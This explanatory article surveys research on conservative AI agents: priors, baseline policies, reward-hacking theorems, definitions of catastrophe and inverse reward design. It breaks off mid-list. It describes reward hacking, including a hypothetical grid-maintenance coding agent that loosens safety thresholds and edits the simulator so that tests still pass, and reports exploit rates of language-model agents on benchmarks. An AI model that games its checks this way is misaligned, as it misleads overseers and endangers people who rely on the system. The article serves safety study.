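# Conservative agents: how prior beliefs and baseline policies limit risky behaviour in learning systems

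## What makes an agent conservative

A conservative agent is an AI system that avoids novel or drastic actions when it cannot be sure that its stated objective is the one its designer meant, or that what it has learned about the world still holds. Cohen and Hutter (2020) observe in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a designer who could define every bad outcome could program the agent to avoid them all. In a complex environment nobody can write that list, so the designer needs an agent that also avoids failures no one thought to name. Researchers have tried to produce this caution using the agent's initial beliefs, a human who can take over, a trusted policy that it must stay close to, or the state of the world when it starts.

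### Agents, rewards and beliefs

At each step, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, from what it has seen so far. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Under a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that raise this value by trial and error.

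The intended reward is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. The agent works with a proxy reward, which only approximates it. Engineers write some proxies by hand and learn others from data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, engineers fit a neural network to people's choices between outputs and use its scores as the reward. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy but badly on the intended reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator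 so that the tests still pass. These changes increase the agent's reward but also raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

The agent is uncertain about its environment too. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any sequence of actions. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a weight w(ν) to each world-model ν, and turns it into a posterior as data come in:

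w(ν | history) ∝ w(ν) × (probability under ν of the observations and rewards so far, given the actions)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the agent rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It can then judge a policy by its average value over all the world-models, weighted by the posterior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes the agent's beliefs as a mixture of this kind and assumes that the mixture includes the true environment. This assumption matters because an agent that gives the true environment zero weight will never come to believe in it, whatever it observes.

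In theoretical work the prior commonly favours simple hypotheses. Simplicity here means a short description length, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object or decides whether an event has happened. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, suggest picturing the programming language as an idealised Python that never runs out of memory. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior typically gives a hypothesis whose shortest program has n bits a weight of about 2^−n, so each further bit halves the weight. No computer can calculate the most general prior of this type exactly, so theorems that use it describe an ideal agent. Priors also differ in whose uncertainty they represent. Cohen and Hutter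 build theirs into the agent, whereas the prior in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* represents what the designer does not yet know.

### Why a better reward function is not enough

The obvious remedy for reward hacking is to write a better proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked how good it would have to be in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a proxy and the intended reward function hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy value but lowers the intended value, and unhackable if no change of policy does so.

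Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with an intended reward of 1 per room. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, even though it leaves out a room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen (1 against 0), while the intended reward ranks them the other way round (1 against 2).

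The proxy is safe when the robot either cleans a room or does not, but it stops being safe when the robot can choose the probability of cleaning each room. If the robot raises its chance of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and lowers its chance of cleaning the kitchen by 0.5, its proxy value rises by 0.1 and its intended value falls by 0.4. The general theorem uses the same kind of adjustment. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by the (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Value is therefore linear in these counts. When the agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction, some adjustment will raise one value and lower the other, unless one value is constant or both rise in exactly the same direction.

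Over all stochastic policies in a finite environment, two reward functions are therefore unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues mention only the constant case in their abstract, but their theorem allows for both. A constant proxy is useless, and a proxy with the identical ranking is equivalent to the intended reward except in scale. It does not help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

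For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, used in their proof but missing from their theorem, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. It also extends the impossibility result from rewards to world-models. If two models of how the environment responds to actions rank policies differently, and neither makes all policies equal, then any policy set with room for small adjustments contains two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. For world-models, even a finite policy set does not generally prevent such reversals, but their size can be bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models' transition probabilities differ by at most δ, two policies cannot be ranked in opposite orders by more than ε in each model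 as long as the planning horizon 1/(1−γ) is shorter than √(ε/δ). The bound on ε is about 100δ at a horizon of 10 steps and about 10,000δ at 100 steps, so an agent that plans far ahead needs a very accurate model.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts any case in which the proxy reward and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and even if no training run would find those policies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use tools, reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found worse results when they ran four models in small text-based test worlds, each with a reward the agent observes and a hidden one that represents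 the designer's intent. In one of these worlds, the shorter path crosses a hazardous area. All four models preferred that path, with or without a supervisor present, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward against 13.39 on the hidden one. The failures across these tests may be due in part to prompts that didn't tell the models what the task was. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal of a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, though another model reached 48.42 without being told. Reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap between the two rewards.

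In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that when a sufficiently capable agent fully optimises a proxy reward, its competence could make the result very bad. An untrained humanoid robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent one that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world. They prove that a safe proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the intended reward. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list in case the earlier ones prove unattainable. For the grid-coding agent, they loosely estimate it at millions or billions of terabytes. The theorem assumes that knowing how desirable one outcome is reveals nothing about any other or, in a second version, reveals something only about outcomes in the same cluster of similar ones.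 Human preferences are surely more regular than that (one prohibition on killing covers many unrelated outcomes), so the estimate deserves less confidence than the general claim that a safe proxy needs a lot of information.

Both groups recommend that designers limit the agent as well as improve the reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or controlling optimisation, unless one gives up optimising rewards. Marklund and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can be better than no information if the agent optimises it gently enough.

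### The corridor and the shortcut

A delivery robot can reach its destination by a corridor it knows, worth 5, or by a shortcut it has never driven. The proxy reward for the shortcut is 10, but its intended value is 10 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. The shortcut might end in a stairwell or run through a room where the designer never wanted a robot. The human driver who used to make these deliveries took the shortcut once in 1,000 trips.

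| Decision rule | Corridor | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | 5 | 10 | Shortcut |
| Maximise expected intended value | 5 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6 | Shortcut |
| Plan for the worst case | 5 | −30 | Corridor |

The middle row shows that uncertainty alone does not make an agent conservative. This robot assigns the correct probability to the danger and still takes the shortcut. It switches to the corridor only when the probability p of the bad case exceeds 1/8, because the shortcut's expected value, 10 − 40p, then falls below the corridor's value of 5. Suppose the robot notices a warning sign that is twice as likely in the bad case as in the good one. Bayes' rule raises p from 0.1 to about 0.18, which lowers the shortcut's expected value to about 2.7, so the robot takes the corridor.

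If the shortcut is in fact harmless, the robot that plans for the worst gives up 5 on every trip and never learns that the shortcut is safe.

The example is also a small case of hackability. Let q be the probability that the robot takes the shortcut. Its proxy value is 5 + 5q. Its intended value is the same in the good case but 5 − 35q in the bad case, where any increase in proxy value therefore lowers the intended value. The robot receives a proxy reward of 10 for taking the shortcut in both cases, so it cannot learn which case it is in by optimising the proxy.

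### Four objects of caution

The word "conservative" has no settled meaning in this literature. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservatism (AI)* page is a stub that lists posts on pessimism, "conservative agency" and keeping control of advanced AI, but gives no common definition. It helps to ask what the agent is cautious about, because the delivery robot could stay in the corridor for any of four reasons.

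An agent may avoid a shortcut because it is unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter use "conservative" in this sense, for an agent that takes a novel sequence of actions only when it is quite sure that its world-model generalises to that sequence. A crude version would repeat only what a trusted human has done in the same state. That may work for a weak agent in a simple environment, but in a complex one the same state rarely recurs, so the agent needs some way to judge what counts as new. This kind of caution fades with experience, because after 500 uneventful trips the shortcut is no longer novel.

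An agent can remain uncertain about the reward even after it has learned its environment. The robot may know every metre of the shortcut and still not know whether the designer wants it to drive through the room at the end. One response is to treat the stated reward as evidence about the designer's intent rather than as a definitive statement of it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adopts this view from earlier work on reward specification.

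A robot that is cautious about departing from a baseline policy, meaning a trusted or typical way of behaving, compares its behaviour with the driver's. It would take the shortcut only rarely, because the driver did, whatever the robot knows about the route. If the driver had used the shortcut on half of all trips, the robot could do so too, even if the driver had been wrong about it. This approach relies on the idea that designers write proxies with ordinary behaviour in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy by its correlation with the intended reward in the situations that arise under such a policy.

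Finally, the robot may be cautious about changing the world. Suppose it would knock over a vase if it took the shortcut. A cautious robot would avoid the shortcut for that reason, but could take a route nobody has tried if it left everything as it was. This caution makes sense because the present state of the world is far from arbitrary. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues point out that people have spent a long time improving their surroundings, which therefore carry information about what people want. Evolution has also fitted humans to their surroundings, such as the oxygen in the air. Breaking the vase would leave things worse than if nobody had deployed the robot, but the paper's definition of catastrophe requires an agent to undo such benefits on a large scale.

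### Conservative concepts

All four kinds of caution concern an agent's actions, but a related proposal concerns what the agent takes its goal to include. In the Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary*, the aim is to find a concept that is simple but covers as few instances as possible. Suppose a teacher says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these examples but also admits −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and is more conservative. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is even more conservative, but it is no longer simple and would never admit a new case.

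An agent that has seen five burritos and five other objects should be able to make a sixth burrito that is not poisonous. The teacher could show it a poisoned burrito as a negative example, but would then need another example for each other poison. A narrow concept of a burrito relies instead on similarity to the positive examples, none of which contain poison.

A heavy penalty on false positives is not enough to make a classifier conservative if it applies only to labelled examples, although readers who discussed the article suggested that conservatism is just such a penalty. The rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven examples, so it incurs no penalty, and a preference for simplicity then selects it. The classifier has to be cautious about cases that the data leave open.

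An agent with a conservative concept of its goal can still pursue that goal by risky means. The delivery robot could count a delivery as complete only when the right parcel is undamaged at the right door, and still take the shortcut to get there. Arbital uses the separate term "conservative planning" for caution about the means, such as cooking a burrito from shop ingredients instead of building nanomachinery to assemble one, and suggests that an agent could flag an unusual step for a person to check. A narrow concept may also fail under enough optimisation, because the agent might find a dangerous object that still fits it.

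## Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

In the corridor example, the bad case had a probability of 0.1. This could be a belief that the designer programmed into the delivery robot, which the robot uses to choose its route. It could also express the designer's own uncertainty, before deployment, about what lies along the shortcut and whether they want a robot there. Researchers call both a prior and write both as a probability distribution over environments and rewards. But the agent's prior helps produce its behaviour, while the designer's prior is a standard for judging it.

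### The agent's prior is part of the design

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to evaluate an agent's policy by the prior that the designer installed in it. That prior is a component of the algorithm and helps to determine the policy, so it is part of what the designer needs to evaluate. They therefore evaluate the policy by the beliefs of the designer or some third party.

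Suppose the designer gives the robot a prior probability of 0.01 for the bad case. Under that prior the shortcut is worth 10 − 40 × 0.01 = 9.6, so the robot's choice looks excellent. If the designer thinks the probability is 0.3, the shortcut is worth 10 − 40 × 0.3 = −2 by the designer's own beliefs. A Bayesian agent maximises expected value under its own prior, so a high score under that prior shows only that the optimisation worked.

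AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with a simplicity prior over all computable environments, is an extreme example of this. A standard intelligence score for such agents averages their performance over environments, giving simpler ones more weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that if the score uses a different simplicity prior from AIXI's, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, and any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the highest. The two priors need to differ only in the programming language used to measure simplicity. Experience doesn't reliably correct a bad prior, because an agent that acts on it may never explore enough to lose the bias.

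An experiment with a far simpler agent shows how an installed prior can affect safety. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that tries to avoid unsafe states while it is still learning. One part of it seeks reward and another can veto actions. For each state and action, the vetoing part keeps a count for every possible next state. Each count divided by the total gives an estimated probability, and each observed transition adds 1 to its count. The prior consists of the starting counts. From the current counts the agent estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state within two steps, and it permits an action only if

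estimated risk + √(variance × C/(1−C)) ≤ risk threshold

Here the variance measures how unsure the agent is of its risk estimate. C is the confidence the agent requires, which falls as it revisits a state. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

The task was to cross a slippery bridge on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent moved as intended 96% of the time and otherwise slipped in a random direction, so with five actions each wrong outcome had a true probability of 1%. These are averages over 10 agents, each with 500 attempts:

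| Starting counts (intended outcome : each other outcome) | Initial belief about each wrong outcome | Risk threshold | Crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 20% | 0.33 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 12 : 1 | 6.25% | 0.01 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 96 : 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 96 : 1 | 1% | 0.0033 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

At a threshold of 0.01, the agent with the correct and more confident prior entered unsafe states almost 30 times as often as the agent with the 12 : 1 prior. Mitta and colleagues explain that it correctly estimated the risk of slipping into an adjacent unsafe square at about 1%, which the threshold allowed, so it regularly walked next to unsafe squares. The other agent overestimated that risk at 6.25% and kept a square further away, which gave it an unintended safety margin. The accurate agent's 14.4 failures amount to nearly 3% of attempts, because the 1%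 limit applied to each action rather than to a whole crossing. When the designers tightened the threshold to 0.0033, the accurate prior gave more crossings than any other setting in the table and only 1.1 failures.

The accidental margin did not carry over to a version with nine actions. The 12 : 1 prior led to 14.5 failures there, and the 96 : 1 prior to 15.4. Agents with the 12 : 1 prior crossed only 17.6 times in 500 attempts. Adding more doubt does not make an agent safer either. With five actions, equal starting counts and a threshold of 0.01, every action near an unsafe square looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If that action did no harm, its estimated risk became the lowest, and the agent repeated it on every return. One agent kept choosing to stay in the same square until it slipped off. Even with 1,500 attempts, agents with this prior averaged 417.9 failures and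 often never learned a good route.

### What the designer does not know

The designer's prior covers how the environment responds to actions, what state it is in when the agent arrives, and the intended reward. Marklund and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about these. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of facts, such as whether the shortcut ends in a stairwell. Specification uncertainty remains even when the designer has all the facts, because they have not yet written them down. A designer who could eventually describe an environment in Python does not know before starting which program they will write. Similarly, someone who knows how to compute the thousandth digit of π may not know what it is.

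Uncertainty about how the environment works or about its present state can be of either kind. Uncertainty about the intended reward is only specification uncertainty, because Marklund and colleagues assume that people could state their preferences in full if they had enough time. This is a strong assumption. Someone who has never thought about robots in the spare bedroom may form a preference by thinking about it, in which case no earlier preference existed for the prior to describe. The assumption gives the theory a definite reward function to work with, but where preferences are unsettled the designer's prior has no clear object. (An agent that has to learn preferences from people faces the separate problem of errors in its own prior over them.)

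The agent's performance is its expected return under the designer's prior. The expectation also covers the policies that the design process might produce, because the designer will build some of what they know into the agent. This measure therefore evaluates the design process before the designer has worked out the details, and a particular finished agent may do much better or worse.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

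Calling a performance catastrophic requires comparing it with some reference point. Much theoretical work uses the best possible performance, but an agent can fall short of that and still do a great deal of good. The worst possible performance is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with agents that cause harm while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest. Such harm is usually milder than deliberate cruelty. They propose two other reference points.

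Baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and the world continues from its present state. Performance below it is detrimental. Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a sequence of states that is independent of the intended reward and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest program. It represents a world that owes nothing to anyone's preferences. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

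V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1−η)V∅

The threshold equals the baseline at η = 0 and falls to the level of an arbitrary world at η = 1. Random actions would not work as the lower reference point, because an agent that presses buttons at random usually changes very little.

The paper works out both values for a 48 × 48 grid whose edges wrap around. The state of the world is a position on the grid. The designer wants it to be near one square and far from another, and the reward at a position is

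exp(−a²/50) − exp(−b²/50)

where a is the distance in steps to the desired square and b the distance to the detested one. The reward is thus near 1 around the desired square and near −1 around the detested one. Under the designer's prior, each of these squares is equally likely to be anywhere. The expected reward at any given position is therefore 0, and so is the orthogonal value, whichever distribution happens to be simplest.

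The baseline does better because people have already been at work. The starting position lies within a random radius of the desired square, on average 9.6 steps, and without the agent it moves one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quality of the starting position contributes about 4.1 and further improvement about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8 and the threshold for η = 0.5 is about 3.9.

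An agent in this grid that always stayed put would earn about 4.1, making it 0.47-catastrophic, almost halfway down the scale, even though it had damaged nothing. In the example the agent's actions replace the human ones, so the designer loses all future progress if the agent is idle. Marklund and colleagues describe catastrophe as undoing the benefits of human activity, but their formula gives equal weight to benefits that people were still going to create.

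They also concede that nobody would call any path through this grid a catastrophe, and they use the computer game Minecraft to argue that the drop from baseline to orthogonal value should be called one. A world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block, has 440^(10^9) possible arrangements. A human player has spent a long time building a city, and the designer may now deploy an agent to help. The designer would hate some possible cities, such as one where every building resembles a giant spider.

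In Python, the expression that gives every arrangement the same probability takes 12 symbols. An arrangement drawn this way almost certainly contains no city. Another distribution of 12 symbols or fewer could do better only by favouring arrangements with good buildings and parks, and a program that describes those presumably needs more than 12 symbols. The simplest distribution is at least as short as the uniform one, so an arrangement drawn from it almost certainly contains no city either. Spider buildings also take many symbols to describe, which is why orthogonal value remains far above the worst case.

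A theorem in the paper's appendix supports part of this reasoning. Let C be description length, A the number of symbols in the programming language and c a constant that depends on the language. The probability that a distribution p gives to an item x satisfies

p(x) ≤ A^−(C(x) − C(p) − 2 log C(p) − c)

The proof sorts items from most to least probable under p. The program for p and an item x's place in the list together identify x, so if p is simple and x needs a long description, x must come late in the list. Its probability is then low, because the item in place k cannot have a probability above 1/k. A further result uses the share of programs that produce a member of a set to bound the probability of landing in that set. Sets matter here because many different cities would please the designer.

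### Where the definition strains

The constant c allows the conclusion to differ in awkward programming languages. If a language were constructed so that the best possible city was the simplest state, orthogonal value could be excellent. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect the conclusion to be the same in every commonly used language as in Python, but they leave open why it should be.

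Simplicity priors are known to have this weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a change of language alters description lengths by no more than a constant, so a predictor with a simplicity prior makes only a bounded number of extra errors on a computable sequence. AIXI has no such guarantee. One could require a language that a short program can translate into a reference language, but someone would still have to choose the reference. Orthogonal value is also vulnerable to the choice of language, because it depends on which single distribution has the shortest program. A constant of a few thousand symbols matters little for long programs but can completely reorder programs of about 12 symbols.

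Specification uncertainty gives the definition some protection against the choice of language. A language can make the designer's ideal city its simplest state only if that city is written into it, but the designer's prior spreads over many possible ideals. In the grid example, the choice of language makes no difference because every path that is independent of the reward is worth 0. In Minecraft, a language with houses and gardens built in could still raise orthogonal value, since most designers would want those whatever the details.

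The definition also requires the baseline value to be higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues mention a contrived grid where people have brought the state close to the detested square and keep making things worse. If that gave a baseline of −7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, the threshold for η = 0.5 would be −3.9. An agent that raised the value from −7.8 to −5 would then count as 0.5-catastrophic even though it had improved matters. They say that the definition has no meaning in such cases. A less contrived problem arises when the baseline is only slightly above the orthogonal value, as it might be for a world already heading for ruin. If the baseline is 0.1 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that reduces the value to the designer by just 0.1 counts as fully catastrophic.

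Performance is an average under the designer's prior, so it can also be high despite a small chance of disaster. Without the robot, the human driver continues making deliveries worth about 5 each. A robot that always takes the shortcut has an expected value of 6. Because this is above the baseline, the design is not detrimental under the definition, even though one such robot in ten ends up with the −30 outcome. A designer who wants to rule out rare disasters needs a separate limit on their probability or size.

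### A definition based on the worst case

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) applies the term η-catastrophic to the agent's value function instead of its performance. A value function is η-catastrophic if optimising it ever harder eventually brings expected human value to η or below, whatever the optimisation method or starting distribution over world states. Here η is an amount of value, so a smaller η means a worse result. Full catastrophe means the worst possible state, which Marklund and colleagues associate with a malicious agent.

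In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. Human value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one of them makes a needless turn, and 0 if both turn and crash. An agent that agrees about the first three settings but gives the crash a value of 1 is fully catastrophic. If human operators would have sent both trains straight and the simplest distribution is uniform over the four settings, Marklund's reference values are 0.9 and 0.5. The crash is then worse than the orthogonal value of 0.5, as it should be, but the milder needless turn, worth 0.7, also counts as 0.5-catastrophic. Orthogonal value is a sensible marker of disaster only in worlds like Minecraft, where almost every arbitrary state is very bad.

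Cross and colleagues ask how closely a proxy must match human values to exclude catastrophe. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic. In a continuous world, a proxy can agree with human values to within any tolerance on all but a tiny fraction of states and still be catastrophic. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at its worst point, so that the proxy's value is highest there. It is also not enough for the agent to care about everything people care about. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may trade them off differently from its owner and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

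These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to find one, and Cross and colleagues say that the spiked proxy is not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require a prior over the value functions that training produces. A simplicity prior is the obvious candidate, but the probability it assigns to any given function again depends on the choice of universal machine, which plays the role of a programming language.

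### Fixed objectives and capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues do use a designer's prior to reach a conclusion about which agents are dangerous, but with different reference values. Contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the intended reward. Primordial value, V̄, is the best expected result of fully optimising a reward function chosen with no such information. In their later paper, they reject a definition like that of V̄ because its validity depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is far from obvious.

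The theorem concerns rewards that depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brought them about. The designer has to settle the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Besides treating the desirability of each outcome as separate, the theorem assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable. If the resulting performance is to reach a safety threshold V† between primordial and contemporary value, the proxy must carry at least

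(1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the intended reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any single outcome, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the intended reward that results from optimising the uninformed function. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, in this case between two coins with the given chances of heads. With less information than this, the agent's performance is catastrophic in the paper's sense.

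A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose outcomes are either safe or unsafe and fall at random into a million groups, and the environment will make the outcomes of just one group attainable. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. Each group needs its own information, so the proxy needs a million times as much information as it would for one group. A policy chosen at random, however, will probably lead to a safe outcome if most policies do.

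The bound depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. With p at one in a million, V† at 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A person choosing between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but conceivable. If V̄ + σ̄/2 is 2^−1000 instead, the bound is still only about 62 megabytes. The paper's far larger estimate for the electricity grid starts from the space needed to write down one complete outcome, but identifying some safe outcome takes much less information if many outcomes are safe. The requirement could still be enormous in a world like Minecraft, where good arrangements are an extremely small fraction of the total.

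In the same paper's result on gentle optimisation, the designer begins with a distribution P₀ that gives equal probability to all the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the reward. The agent then chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where λ sets how hard it optimises. Suppose there is some chance that the policies in P₀, though equally good on paper, really differ in value. Then for any information budget above zero, however small, some proxy within that budget and some positive λ give a performance above V₀. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. The penalty is infinite for any policy outside P₀, so the agent can only shift probability among policies that the designer already considered as good as any.

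The result shows that a suitable λ exists but not how to find it, and the gain over V₀ may be tiny. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early, and both also limit what the model can achieve. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest letting the agent revise its proxy as it works, by asking the designer about doubtful outcomes or by inferring what people want from the state of the world. Their impossibility theorem does not cover such an agent, because it assumes the proxy never changes after deployment.

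## Caution about which reward was intended

An agent can begin to revise its stated reward before it asks anyone a question. A designer usually writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that an agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, and stay uncertain about what they want elsewhere. This gives the agent a posterior over possible intended rewards, so it can avoid actions that score very badly under some of them.

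### From the stated reward to the intended one

The model assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass and whether the robot reached its target. Write s for the weights the designer stated and w for a candidate set of intended weights. Let φ(s) be the average features that an agent would produce in the training environment if it optimised s. The designer makes mistakes, but is more likely to state weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by the intended weights:

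P(s | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(s))

Here w·φ(s) is the value of the resulting behaviour under w. The number β expresses the designer's competence. At 0 they choose weights at random, and at a high value they almost always choose the best. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior:

P(w | s) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(s)) / Z(w)

The divisor Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(s′)) over every set of weights s′ that the designer could have stated.

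Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tests it in a building where the direct route crosses a carpet. Going round the carpet is worth 8. Crossing it is worth 9 if the designer doesn't mind wheels on the carpet and 5 if they do. The designer can state a reward that sends the robot round or one that sends it across, and chooses the first. With β = 1, a designer who minds would make this choice with probability e^8/(e^8 + e^5), or about 0.95, and one who doesn't mind would make it with probability e^8/(e^8 + e^9), or about 0.27. If the robot initially gave the two possibilities equal probability, its probability that the designer minds is now about 0.78.

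Going round is worth 8 to either designer, so its value alone gives the robot no information. The robot learns only from the divisor, which accounts for the reward that the designer could have stated but didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

The test building has no stairs, so the robot takes the same routes there whatever weight the intended reward gives to stairs. The likelihood is therefore the same for every possible weight, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. Even if the stated reward gives stairs a weight of 0, the robot has no reason to treat that 0 as the intended weight.

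Computing Z(w) exactly means solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have stated. One approximation uses a random sample of these rewards. Another sums over possible journeys instead, which amounts to inferring the reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour φ(s). *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that the robot knows which rewards the designer chose from and how an agent would behave under each. A designer who copied a reward function from an earlier project would mislead a robot that made these assumptions.

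### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, target squares and lava. The intended reward favours reaching a target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. The researchers compared how often lava was entered by a robot that took the proxy literally and by others that used the posterior to plan cautiously.

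In the two simpler versions, the robot had features that identified each terrain. One version just added lava to the test map. The other gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, lava registered as grass on one and as a target on the other. A reward based on either sensor would have worked in training, so the cautious robot went to targets on which both agreed.

The two harder versions had no feature for lava, and each square instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution for its terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains, and the other trained a classifier to recognise them and attached the rewards to its output. The cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one, but every method did much worse with the classifier, which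 sorted each lava square into one of the three known terrains, sometimes as a target, before the robot could reason about it.

This is good evidence that the inference can recover a danger the designer forgot. It is weaker evidence about real design errors, because the researchers drew some proxies at random and set the others themselves. Their error model also assumes that mistakes are independent, but people may repeat the same mistake.

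### Worst cases need a common zero

Maximising expected reward under the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, so it ignores uncertainty about the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled weights from the posterior and chose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

The sample size affects how cautious the robot is. If the bad case has probability 0.1, a sample of 10 includes it 65% of the time and a sample of 50 more than 99% of the time. A danger with probability 0.001 appears in only about 5% of samples of 50, and a robot whose sample misses it will not plan for it.

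The robot can search for the worst weights once for a whole path or separately at every step. Searching at every step is more conservative, because a path can be scored with one set of weights on lava and another on grass. It was also more robust in a preliminary trial. The researchers suggest that this is because each type of square needs only one sampled set of weights that gives it a low reward, whereas the search over whole paths needs a single set that gives every type a low reward.

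Rewards also have no natural zero, which is a problem because a worst-case planner's choice can depend on where zero is set. Suppose the corridor is worth 5, and the shortcut is worth 10 in the good case and −30 in the bad one. If the corridor counts as 0 in both cases, the shortcut is worth +5 or −35, and a worst-case planner stays in the corridor. If the shortcut counts as 0 instead, the corridor is worth −5 or +35, and the same planner takes the shortcut because 0 is better than the corridor's worst case of −5. The difference between the routes in each case is the same under both scorings, so a planner that maximised expected value would not change its choice.

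Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways of fixing the zero:

- They set the value of the starting state to 0 under every candidate reward. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is.
- They set the average features from training to 0. A very uncertain robot then tries to reproduce what it would have done in training.
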